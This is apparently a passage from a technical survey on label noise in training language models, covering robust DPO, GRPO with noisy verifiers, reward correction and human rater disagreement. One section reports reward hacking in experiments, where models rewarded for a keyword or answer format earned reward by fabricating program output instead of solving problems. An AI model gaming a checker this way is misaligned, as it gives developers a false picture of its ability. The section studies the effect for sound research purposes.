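They tested the method on film reviews from IMDb. The language model, GPT-2 Large, had to complete a review positively from its first 20 tokens (words or word fragments). A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs in which the better review scored at least 0.1 higher, and trained on 10,000 of these with 40% of the preferences flipped. The table gives the mean true reward after training. The second column is for DPO, and the third is for RLHF with a separate reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

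| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best on flipped labels in both columns. Smoothing made DPO worse, as the earlier calculation suggests, but improved PPO, which the calculation doesn't explain. Plain DPO was also unstable, and its mean reward fell from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400.

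The test can't measure the size of the noise factor. A reward of 0.99 is about as high as the classifier's score can go, so the test couldn't detect any remaining harm to robust DPO. The data also depart from the theorem's assumptions, because the review with the higher score is always preferred, while under Bradley–Terry the other review would sometimes be preferred.

In a second test, they used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue without adding flips. They didn't know the true flip rate, so they tried assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. Judged by GPT-4, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters improved its win rate over its starting point by 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with conservative DPO. With GPT-2 Large and a different judge, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. These results are encouraging, but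 they don't show that 10% of the human labels were random errors, because robust DPO also pushes harder on every label, which might help for other reasons.

### Rewards from an automatic checker

To train models on mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic checker, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is closer to the online protocol than DPO is, because the checker labels the current model's answers at every step. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

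1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The model's weights change so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

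El Mansouri and colleagues derive what random flips do to the advantage. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a question is right. As before, flips change a true reward r to ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)r on average. They change the average reward, p, in the same way, and subtracting one from the other leaves

expected advantage before division = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)(r − p)

The flips shrink every expected advantage by the same factor. For example, if the model solves a question 40% of the time, flips with ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.1 reduce the expected advantage of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.42.

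Dividing by the standard deviation might seem to undo this. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that it does so exactly, because GRPO's advantages stay the same if all the rewards are multiplied by a constant. But flips multiply only the average rewards by a constant. Each observed reward is still 0 or 1, and the standard deviation of these rewards includes the variance that the flips add. By the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues, GRPO's expected advantage shrinks by

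(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × (standard deviation of true rewards)/(standard deviation of observed rewards)

With the same flip rates, this factor is 0.71 for a question that the model solves 40% of the time, 0.31 for one it solves 2% of the time and 0.24 for one it solves 98% of the time. So normalisation makes the shrinkage worse on questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. Hou also points to Adam, the usual optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This can offset a uniform shrinkage, but not one that differs between questions.

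### The end point without a KL penalty

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise only slows training or also changes where it ends. They treat each question as a small bandit problem and follow w, the probability of a wrong answer, through GRPO training with very small steps. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong kind of answer, w changes at the rate

−η (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) w²(1 − w)²/(standard deviation of observed rewards)

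where η is the learning rate. If ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, this is negative and w falls toward zero, provided that the model sometimes answers correctly at the start. If the rates sum to more than 1, w rises toward 1. Noise below that threshold therefore changes the speed of training but not its end point. In their experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to write Python code from rewards with added flips. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when the rates summed to less than 1 and fell when they summed to more.

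They summarise the slowdown as a constant factor of 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), but their formulas for late training show that the slowdown can grow without limit. With correct labels, w eventually falls like 4/(ηt)² after t steps. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, w falls only like √(ρ₊(1 − ρ₊))/((1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)ηt). At ρ₊ = ρ₋ = 0.2, reducing w to 1% takes about 3.3 times as many steps as with correct labels, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 33 times as many.

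The normalisation causes this. With correct labels, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the model improves, so dividing by it keeps the steps large. Flips prevent the standard deviation from shrinking. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the slowdown does approach a constant, 1/√(1 − ρ₋).

### The end point with a KL penalty

Many developers add a fixed KL penalty, and then noise does change the end point. The calculation is simplest for Dr. GRPO. In each iteration, the policy that maximises the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence is again π₀(a) e^(advantage/β), up to a constant. A right answer's expected advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. If the starting model is right with probability p₀, the trained model's probability p therefore satisfies

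p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^((1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/β)

Training for longer doesn't help, because the model has settled where the pull of the rewards balances the pull toward the starting model. Noise weakens only the pull of the rewards, so the balance point moves closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GRPO. Training on noisy rewards without correcting for the noise still improves on the starting model, but it settles at a strictly lower success rate than training on correct rewards.

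The table applies the formula to a question that the starting model solves 20% of the time, under symmetric noise.

| KL penalty β | Final success rate, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.0% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the upper rows, the shortfall recurs in every round, so the extra mistakes grow in proportion to T and the constant-factor result fails. A developer who knows the flip rates can correct for this by dividing the rewards by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, or equivalently by multiplying β by it. At ρ = 0.2, training with noisy rewards and a penalty of 0.3 ends at the same point as training with correct rewards and a penalty of 0.5.

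The effect is negligible when the penalty is weak. El Mansouri and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their experiments. At that value, even their noisiest setting, with ρ₊ = 0.5 and ρ₋ = 0.4, would leave the final success rate in this example above 99.9%. The permanent loss they prove is therefore unlikely to explain the large losses they measured. Slower and less stable learning over a limited number of steps seems a better explanation. The theory also assumes that the optimiser finds the exact maximum and considers one question at a time, whereas a neural network shares its weights among all questions.

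### Correcting the rewards

In Dr. GRPO, corrected rewards give the same expected gradient as true rewards. GRPO's normalisation cancels this linear correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the observed standard deviation with their estimate of the true one.

The first test of the method used artificial reward flips at known rates. Two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, were trained with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With correct rewards, they reached accuracies of 74.3% and 65.7%. The table gives their accuracies with flipped rewards.

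| ρ₊ (right answers rejected) | ρ₋ (wrong answers accepted) | Noise factor | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
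| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in all ten cases. It also helped three larger models on the harder MATH benchmark. For example, with ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.1, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 39.5% to 45.2%, compared with 52.2% with correct rewards.

It's less clear why the correction works. In the first three rows, Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with correct ones, and removing noise can't explain that. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also helps the model generalise by acting as regularisation. But in Dr. GRPO with a single pair of flip rates, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, which is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty and taking larger steps. A fair test would therefore compare it with an uncorrected run in which the KL penalty and step size had been retuned.

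They then replaced the artificial flips with real reward models, whose scores they turned into rewards of 1 or 0. To estimate the flip rates, they set aside 20% of the data and introduced mistakes into half of the correct solutions. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. Another, based on Llama 3.1, accepted 22% and rejected 32%.

The largest gain in mathematics was 6.7 points, when Llama-3.2-1B went from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath. The other three combinations gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. In code generation, where the reward model approved 53% of wrong solutions, Qwen gained 1.5 points (from 9.0% to 10.5%) and Llama gained 0.1.

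Two details suggest caution. First, AceMath has the lower noise factor, 1.7 against 2.2, yet both models ended up less accurate with it than with the other reward model. The flip rates evidently don't capture everything that matters about the reward models' errors. The reward models are frozen, so they repeat the same mistakes, and the deliberately damaged solutions may not resemble the errors that a model makes in training. Second, El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the linear correction alone, which by their own argument should change nothing. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. They used fixed random seeds, so differences of a few points may be due as much to chance or implementation details as to the correction.

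Hou ran two seeds and found less damage from light noise. A model with 1 billion parameters solved 18.3% of GSM8K test problems before training and 44.4% after 80 steps of GRPO with an accurate checker. When the checker flipped 10% of its verdicts at random, the two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain. With 30% flips, they kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a validation set after 60 steps. By the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² rule, labels with 30% flips provide as much information as about a sixth as many correct labels. The runs still kept most of the gain, probably because accuracy was levelling off and the last labels added little.

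The same checker did much more harm when Hou used it to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. Selection kept only 57% of the possible gain when 10% of verdicts were flipped, and 14% when 30% were flipped. Picking one answer depends on a few verdicts, while training averages over thousands.

### Errors that the model can seek out

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compare random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question and the answer. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built several kinds of error into an otherwise perfect checker.

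| Checker's error | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Rejects right answers, or accepts wrong ones, at random | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
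| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors changes as the model changes. If the checker wrongly rejects answers in a certain format, the model learns to avoid that format and the errors stop. Wrongful approvals become more common, because the model learns to produce more of the answers that earn them. When the checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers that it approved rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then got the same reward, which left the model little to learn from.

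The two keywords had different effects because a model that began its answers with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up its output. Labelling errors of this kind can be rare at first and still ruin training, so a flip rate measured on the starting model's answers doesn't predict the outcome. In an extreme case from Hou's experiments, the checker looked only at the format of the answer. The model got nearly the maximum reward but kept only 30% and 16% of the accuracy gain in the two runs.

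### Wrong reference answers

The studies disagree most about training data with wrong reference answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) says earlier work had reported that, on the MATH-500 benchmark, a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that training data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were only written differently from the reference.

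They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong reference answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with correct data, and no better than with a reward for format alone. When only 10% of the reference answers were wrong, the loss was 1.5%. Hou found no measurable loss from 10% random flips, which doesn't conflict with this result because Hou's two runs differed by more than 1.5 points.

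At higher noise levels, the kind of error matters more. When a question has a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects every right answer, so ρ₊ = 1, and accepts any answer that matches the wrong reference. Unlike random flips, these errors affect the whole group of answers and recur every time the question comes up. If half of the questions have wrong references, ρ₊ averages about 0.5 across all questions and ρ₋ is small, so the noise factor seems to be only 2 or a little more. But on the affected questions ρ₊ + ρ₋ is at least 1, so the reward is either uninformative or pushes the model toward the wrong answer, and a correction based on the average rates makes that push stronger.

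This matches what Zhu and Kang observed. With half of the references wrong, they tried a correction designed for independent flips and gave it the true noise rates. It did about as well as uncorrected GRPO, as did four other modified algorithms, and all of them were 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with clean data. The wrong references were especially harmful because they came from the model's own mistakes. The model already tended to give those answers, so the average reward in the run with only wrong references was 149% higher than with correct ones.

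Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on corrected ones. The models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the originals. The noise correction again brought no consistent improvement, and it did significantly worse than plain GRPO on one model.

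## Is disagreement among human raters this kind of noise?

Nobody can look up the true label when a person judges which of two answers is more helpful. A developer therefore can't count a human overseer's errors, but can measure how often two people agree on the same items. If raters err at random and independently, the developer can calculate the flip rate ρ from their agreement rate. Real raters only partly meet this condition, because they share some errors and much of their disagreement seems to come from different tastes and beliefs rather than mistakes.

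### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose two raters each err independently with probability ρ. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − ρ)² + ρ² = 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ)

Rearranging gives (1 − 2ρ)² = 2a − 1, and therefore

noise factor = 1/(1 − 2ρ) = 1/√(2a − 1)

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 RLHF study, researchers who compared pairs of summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time. Here 2a − 1 is 0.46 and its square root is 0.68, so ρ is 0.16 and the noise factor is 1.5.

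Other projects have reported agreement rates above and below this one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

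Expertise doesn't reliably raise the agreement rate. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals comparing work from their own occupations agreed 71% of the time, even though they spent over an hour on each comparison on average. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians agreed about 78% of the time when judging whether a chatbot's answers met given criteria. The rate was lowest in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals and their first judgments agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time.

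| Raters and task | Agreement | Flip rate ρ | Noise factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians, health answers | 78% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Professionals, work products | 71% | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers | 63% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Safety researchers, proposals | 53% | 0.38 | 4.1 |

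The last row is very uncertain. It is based on 370 comparisons, so chance could move the agreement rate by about five percentage points either way, and the noise factor is infinite at 50% agreement.

The formula also assumes that both raters are equally reliable. If their flip rates are ρ₁ and ρ₂, then 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ρ₁)(1 − 2ρ₂). This matters for Anthropic's 63% agreement rate, which compares researchers with crowdworkers. If the researchers never err, the crowdworkers' flip rate is 0.37 and the noise factor is 3.8.

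de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, provide a check on the same dataset. They recruited three new raters for each of 1,000 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. When the two labels are equally common, alpha is close to 2a − 1, so the new raters' flip rate would be 0.25. They matched the original label 59% of the time, which puts the flip rate of the original labels at about 0.32.

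The same calculation applies to automated graders. GDPval's grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But if the experts' flip rate is 0.18, the grader's is 0.25, and the noise factor rises from 1.5 to 2.0.

A high published agreement rate may cover only the easier items. After their first judgments, the safety researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Their strongly confident judgments then agreed with those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time, which corresponds to a noise factor of 1.7. Those judgments made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons, and agreement over all 353 was 49%. Baig and colleagues built their final benchmark from confident judgments with a large gap in scores, and estimate 77% agreement on it. If a learner gets labels only for comparisons like these, the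 labels are reliable, but it has no overseer for the other comparisons.

Filtering a dataset can hide disagreement in the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, note that the public version of HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement. They restored all the ratings and measured a weighted kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.389. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes HelpSteer2's successor, reports 0.890. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the successor's use of specialist raters, so filtering may not explain the gap.

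### Errors that raters share

The formula fails badly when raters make the same mistakes. For example, all raters might share a false belief and misjudge every draft that involves it, but err independently 10% of the time on all other drafts.

| Drafts that involve the false belief | True flip rate | Agreement | Flip rate from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 82% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 85.6% | 0.08 |
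| 40% | 0.46 | 89.2% | 0.06 |

As the raters get worse, they agree more, and the formula gives a lower flip rate. Without assuming that raters err independently, we can infer very little about their accuracy from how often they agree. Two raters who agree on 73% of items disagree on 27%, and exactly one of them is wrong on each of those. If they err equally often, each is wrong on at least 13.5% of items. They might both be right or both be wrong on the other 73%, so the flip rate could be anything from 13.5% to 86.5%.

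Raters can also agree often while making many errors of one kind. If 90% of drafts are good and each rater rejects 5% of the good ones but approves 60% of the bad ones, two raters agree 87% of the time. The formula for symmetric noise gives a noise factor of 1.2, but the correct value for class-conditional noise is 1/(1 − 0.05 − 0.6), or 2.9.

Language models can label consistently without labelling accurately. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the standard setting for randomness and 97% at a lower one, while trained human annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. Lowering the randomness makes the model repeat its errors more consistently but adds nothing to what it knows. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models score the same answers and found that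 the spread between models was two to four times the spread between repeated runs of one model. Asking one model ten times therefore mostly repeats the same judgement.

People come to share errors when they talk to each other or follow the same instructions. In the study of summaries, agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons that they had discussed. The formula would give a flip rate of 0.03, but the researchers may have moved closer to the truth or only to each other's views. Baig and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each judgment with those of two researchers who had not taken part in the discussion. For strong-confidence judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Averaging the partners' earlier scores gave 57%, which suggests that the discussions helped by bringing out new information.

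Even tiredness, the classic source of random error, can affect many raters at once. If a whole team labels the hardest items at the end of a long shift, its errors will be correlated with each other and with the items. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes ways to audit for this kind of shared tiredness.

### Slips, ambiguous items and stable differences

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates random disagreement, caused by passing inattention or fatigue, from systematic disagreement, caused by unclear instructions or raters' lasting habits. Random disagreement fits the model of independent flips fairly well. For a regret bound, it helps to divide systematic disagreement into ambiguous items and stable differences between raters. Ambiguous items are flipped more often than clear ones, which can make a worse policy look better.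 Stable differences between raters recur whenever the same kind of item comes up.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the main causes of 129 disagreements from transcripts of the researchers' discussions.

| Main cause | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
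| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the misreadings are clearly slips. Differences in expectations and weights account for 44% of the disagreement, and a researcher would probably apply the same expectations and weights to the next proposal. Some of those expectations must be wrong, but nobody knows yet which ones.

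Ordinary preference data look similar. Zhang and colleagues found that raters clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes. The most common was how long the answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format played a part in 20% and 32% respectively, prompts with several reasonable readings in 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

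*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) attributes less than 25% of the disagreements in these datasets to pure annotation error, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The categories of cause describe only how the two answers differ, so none covers a rater who clicked the wrong button. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a difference in length may not be why two raters disagreed.

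Reading behaviour is more direct evidence. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text and had raters uncover it with the mouse, to record what they read and in what order. Raters who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly and went back and forth between the two answers more often, but they did not skip more of the text. This suggests that the disagreement came more from close calls than from carelessness.

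The flip rate varies because some comparisons are closer calls than others. In the study of summaries, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, which corresponds to flip rates of 0.23 and 0.11. When the flip rate varies, calculating it from the overall agreement rate underestimates the average. For example, if half of the items have a flip rate of 0.05 and half have 0.45, raters agree on 70.5% of them, and the formula gives a flip rate of 0.18, but the true average is 0.25.

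Some disagreement comes from the question raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The noise factor falls from 2.1 to 1.6 for helpfulness and 1.7 for safety. The disagreement about how to trade helpfulness against safety remains, but the developer now has to settle it.

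### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated labels can separate slips from settled opinions. Suppose a rater's settled opinion is wrong with probability s, and a slip reverses the recorded label with probability e. When the same rater labels an item twice, her opinion stays the same but her slips are independent, so the probability b that the two labels agree satisfies 2b − 1 = (1 − 2e)². If two raters' opinions err independently, the probability a that their labels agree satisfies 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)²(1 − 2s)². If different raters agree 73% of the time and the same rater agrees with herself 90% of the time, then e is about 0.05 and s is about 0.12. Most of the overall flip rate of about 0.16 would come from settled opinions, which the rater would repeat if she labelled the item again.

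Few projects collect data on whether raters agree with their own earlier labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report this.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed one of the exceptions. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained their choices. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and Eckman's model implies that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and that a typical judge accepted about 90% of all labels. Yet the annotators had often chosen different labels, with kappas of only 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of them (*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*,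 2026). Many of the disagreements were evidently between labels that the annotators themselves considered defensible.

How much error rates vary between items and between annotators depends on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues treated the consensus label as true, error rates varied far more between items than between annotators. The odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the others, equivalent to error rates of roughly 35% and 6%. They had identified the ambiguous items partly from the labels, so that ratio probably overstates the difference. When they treated each annotator's later verdict as true, nearly all the variation was between annotators.

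They conclude that stable differences between annotators describe this task better than random noise around one truth. The evidence is suggestive, but the study had only four annotators, and those who often reject their own labels may be careless or strict rather than unusual in their interpretations.

Other raters are less consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one person scored the same or nearly the same content more than once. In PRISM, a large international dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, one person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of repeated judgments on prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points.

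Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave identical content two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% came from people with no real preference about the content, and 32% from people who made up a preference on the spot. A person with no preference labels almost at random. These labels are noise in the ordinary sense, but there is no true label for a correction to recover.

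They also argue that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Random answers could produce much of this pattern. If the correct rating for a prompt is 80 and a rater answers at random 30% of the time, the rater's average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71. The finding is good evidence against errors that average to zero on the rating scale, but weaker evidence against random slips.

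### Drawing the rater at random

A developer can make disagreement behave like random noise by drawing a rater at random for each item. If a share m of the rater pool would approve a given draft, a randomly drawn rater approves it with probability m, so the label's error as an estimate of m averages zero. This holds whether the raters who reject the draft are careless, ill-informed or have different tastes.

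Choosing a rater at random for each draft keeps one rater's false belief from causing the same error on every draft. Suppose two of ten raters share a false belief about medicine, and 1,000 drafts depend on it. If one randomly chosen rater labels all of these drafts, there is a 20% chance that every label is wrong and the learner picks up the belief. If a rater is chosen at random for each draft, about 200 labels will be wrong, scattered among 800 correct ones, and the learner can find the better policy. If six of the ten raters held the belief, random assignment would not help.

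When the goal is to satisfy the average rater, disagreement adds no noise factor to the regret bound. Define a policy's loss on a draft as the share of the pool that disagrees with its decision. The raw loss from one random rater is 0 or 1 and equals this share on average, so the learner doesn't have to correct it or know a flip rate. With 100 policies and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most 429, the same bound as with correct labels. Disagreement instead raises the loss of the best policy, against which regret is measured. If raters split 80 to 20 on every draft, even that policy has an average loss of at least 0.2.

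When raters split 80–20, the average disagreement is 0.8 for a decision against the majority and 0.2 for a decision with it. Each extra decision against the majority therefore adds 0.6 to the regret. A regret of 429 allows at most 429/0.6 = 715 such decisions, the same as the earlier bound at ρ = 0.2.

The guarantee requires each item's rater to be drawn at random from the same pool, independently of the item and of earlier labels. Real labelling often doesn't meet this condition. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early dialogue data, so the average judgement in that dataset is mostly theirs, weighted by how much each of them worked. Sending code to programmers and French text to French speakers also makes the draw depend on the item, though usually for good reason. The average for each kind of item is then the average among its specialists, and no other raters are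 included who might disagree with a view the specialists all share.

### Choosing the target

Many researchers have treated disagreement among raters as a nuisance since at least 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate true labels and raters' error rates together. This makes sense for a task with a right answer. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that much of this disagreement is plausible variation, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be valid. If one user wants a short answer and another wants a long one, neither has made an error.

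Both descriptions can produce the same labels, so a learner that sees only one anonymous label per item can't tell them apart. But they imply different targets for the learner. Suppose raters favour short answers by 55 to 45 on 60% of questions, and long answers by 95 to 5 on the other 40%. A policy that always writes short answers matches the majority on 60% of questions, but matches only 35% of individual judgments. Always writing long answers matches the majority on only 40% of questions, but matches 65% of individual judgments. A learner choosing between these policies using labels from random raters will choose long answers, which is right if the target is the average judgment and wrong if it is the majority's verdict.

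Removing inconsistent raters may reduce noise, but it also excludes those people's judgments, so developers can change the target without meaning to. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

Another possible target is what the developer wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers in an early OpenAI project agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, but with their paid labellers on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. Chance agreement is 25%, so these figures are 47%, 17% and 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In the later study of summaries, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers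 on 77% of two-way choices, or 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while researchers were no more consistent with each other than before. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that the earlier labellers had been aiming at something other than what the researchers wanted, and that collecting more labels from them would not have fixed this.

A policy that matches the average judgment can fail a minority every time. If 80% of raters always want blunt answers and 20% always want gentle ones, the best policy that treats everyone alike is always blunt, and a learner with low regret will settle on it. A policy that could vary with the kind of user could satisfy both groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that collect diverse judgments and then reduce them to one selected answer. Recruiting raters who match the public in age or gender may not be enough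 either. *Who and What?* (2026) found that label variation depended largely on how individuals reacted to particular items, more than on such characteristics alone.

A model could at least represent the disagreement among raters. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large study in which two simple methods, training on the full distribution of raters' labels and treating each rater's label as a separate example, did better than more complex ones. But the paper notes that such comparisons measure how closely a model matches the distribution of human labels, not whether it makes good decisions.

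Standard reward models' scores often don't show that raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 scores that combined several raters' judgments. On pairs where the raters agreed, it scored the preferred answer 1.57 points higher on average, on a five-point scale. On pairs where raters strongly preferred different answers, the gap was still 1.34 points. A language model trained with this reward model would be pushed almost as hard toward an answer that only some raters preferred as toward one they all preferred.

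With more than two answers, the target also depends on which answers the developer compares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly combines raters' views by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. In a direct comparison, A beats B by 55 to 45. When the developer compares each pair equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% and C wins 22.5%. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, therefore puts B ahead of A.

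This also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, A would win 55% of its comparisons, C would win 50% and B would win 45%. A would come first again, and assigning raters at random would reproduce the average distorted by their false reports.

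## Should each item be labelled once or several times?

Suppose the developer in the running example can pay for 30,000 labels. Three raters could each label the same 10,000 drafts and let the majority decide, or they could split 30,000 drafts between them and label each one once. Voting gives more accurate labels, but single labelling covers three times as many drafts. If the flips are independent and drafts cost nothing, single labelling is better at every flip rate ρ below 1/2.

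### What a majority vote buys

A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the three labels are wrong, so its flip rate is

ρ₃ = 3ρ²(1 − ρ) + ρ³

At ρ = 0.2 this is 0.104, and a majority of five has a flip rate of 0.058. In general, let ρₖ be the flip rate that remains after a vote among k raters. A label with flip rate ρ is worth about (1 − 2ρ)² of a correct one, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to

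k/(1 − 2ρₖ)²

| Flip rate ρ | Cost with one label per item | Three labels | Five labels | Item price, in labels, above which three beat one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 34 | 38 | 0.7 |

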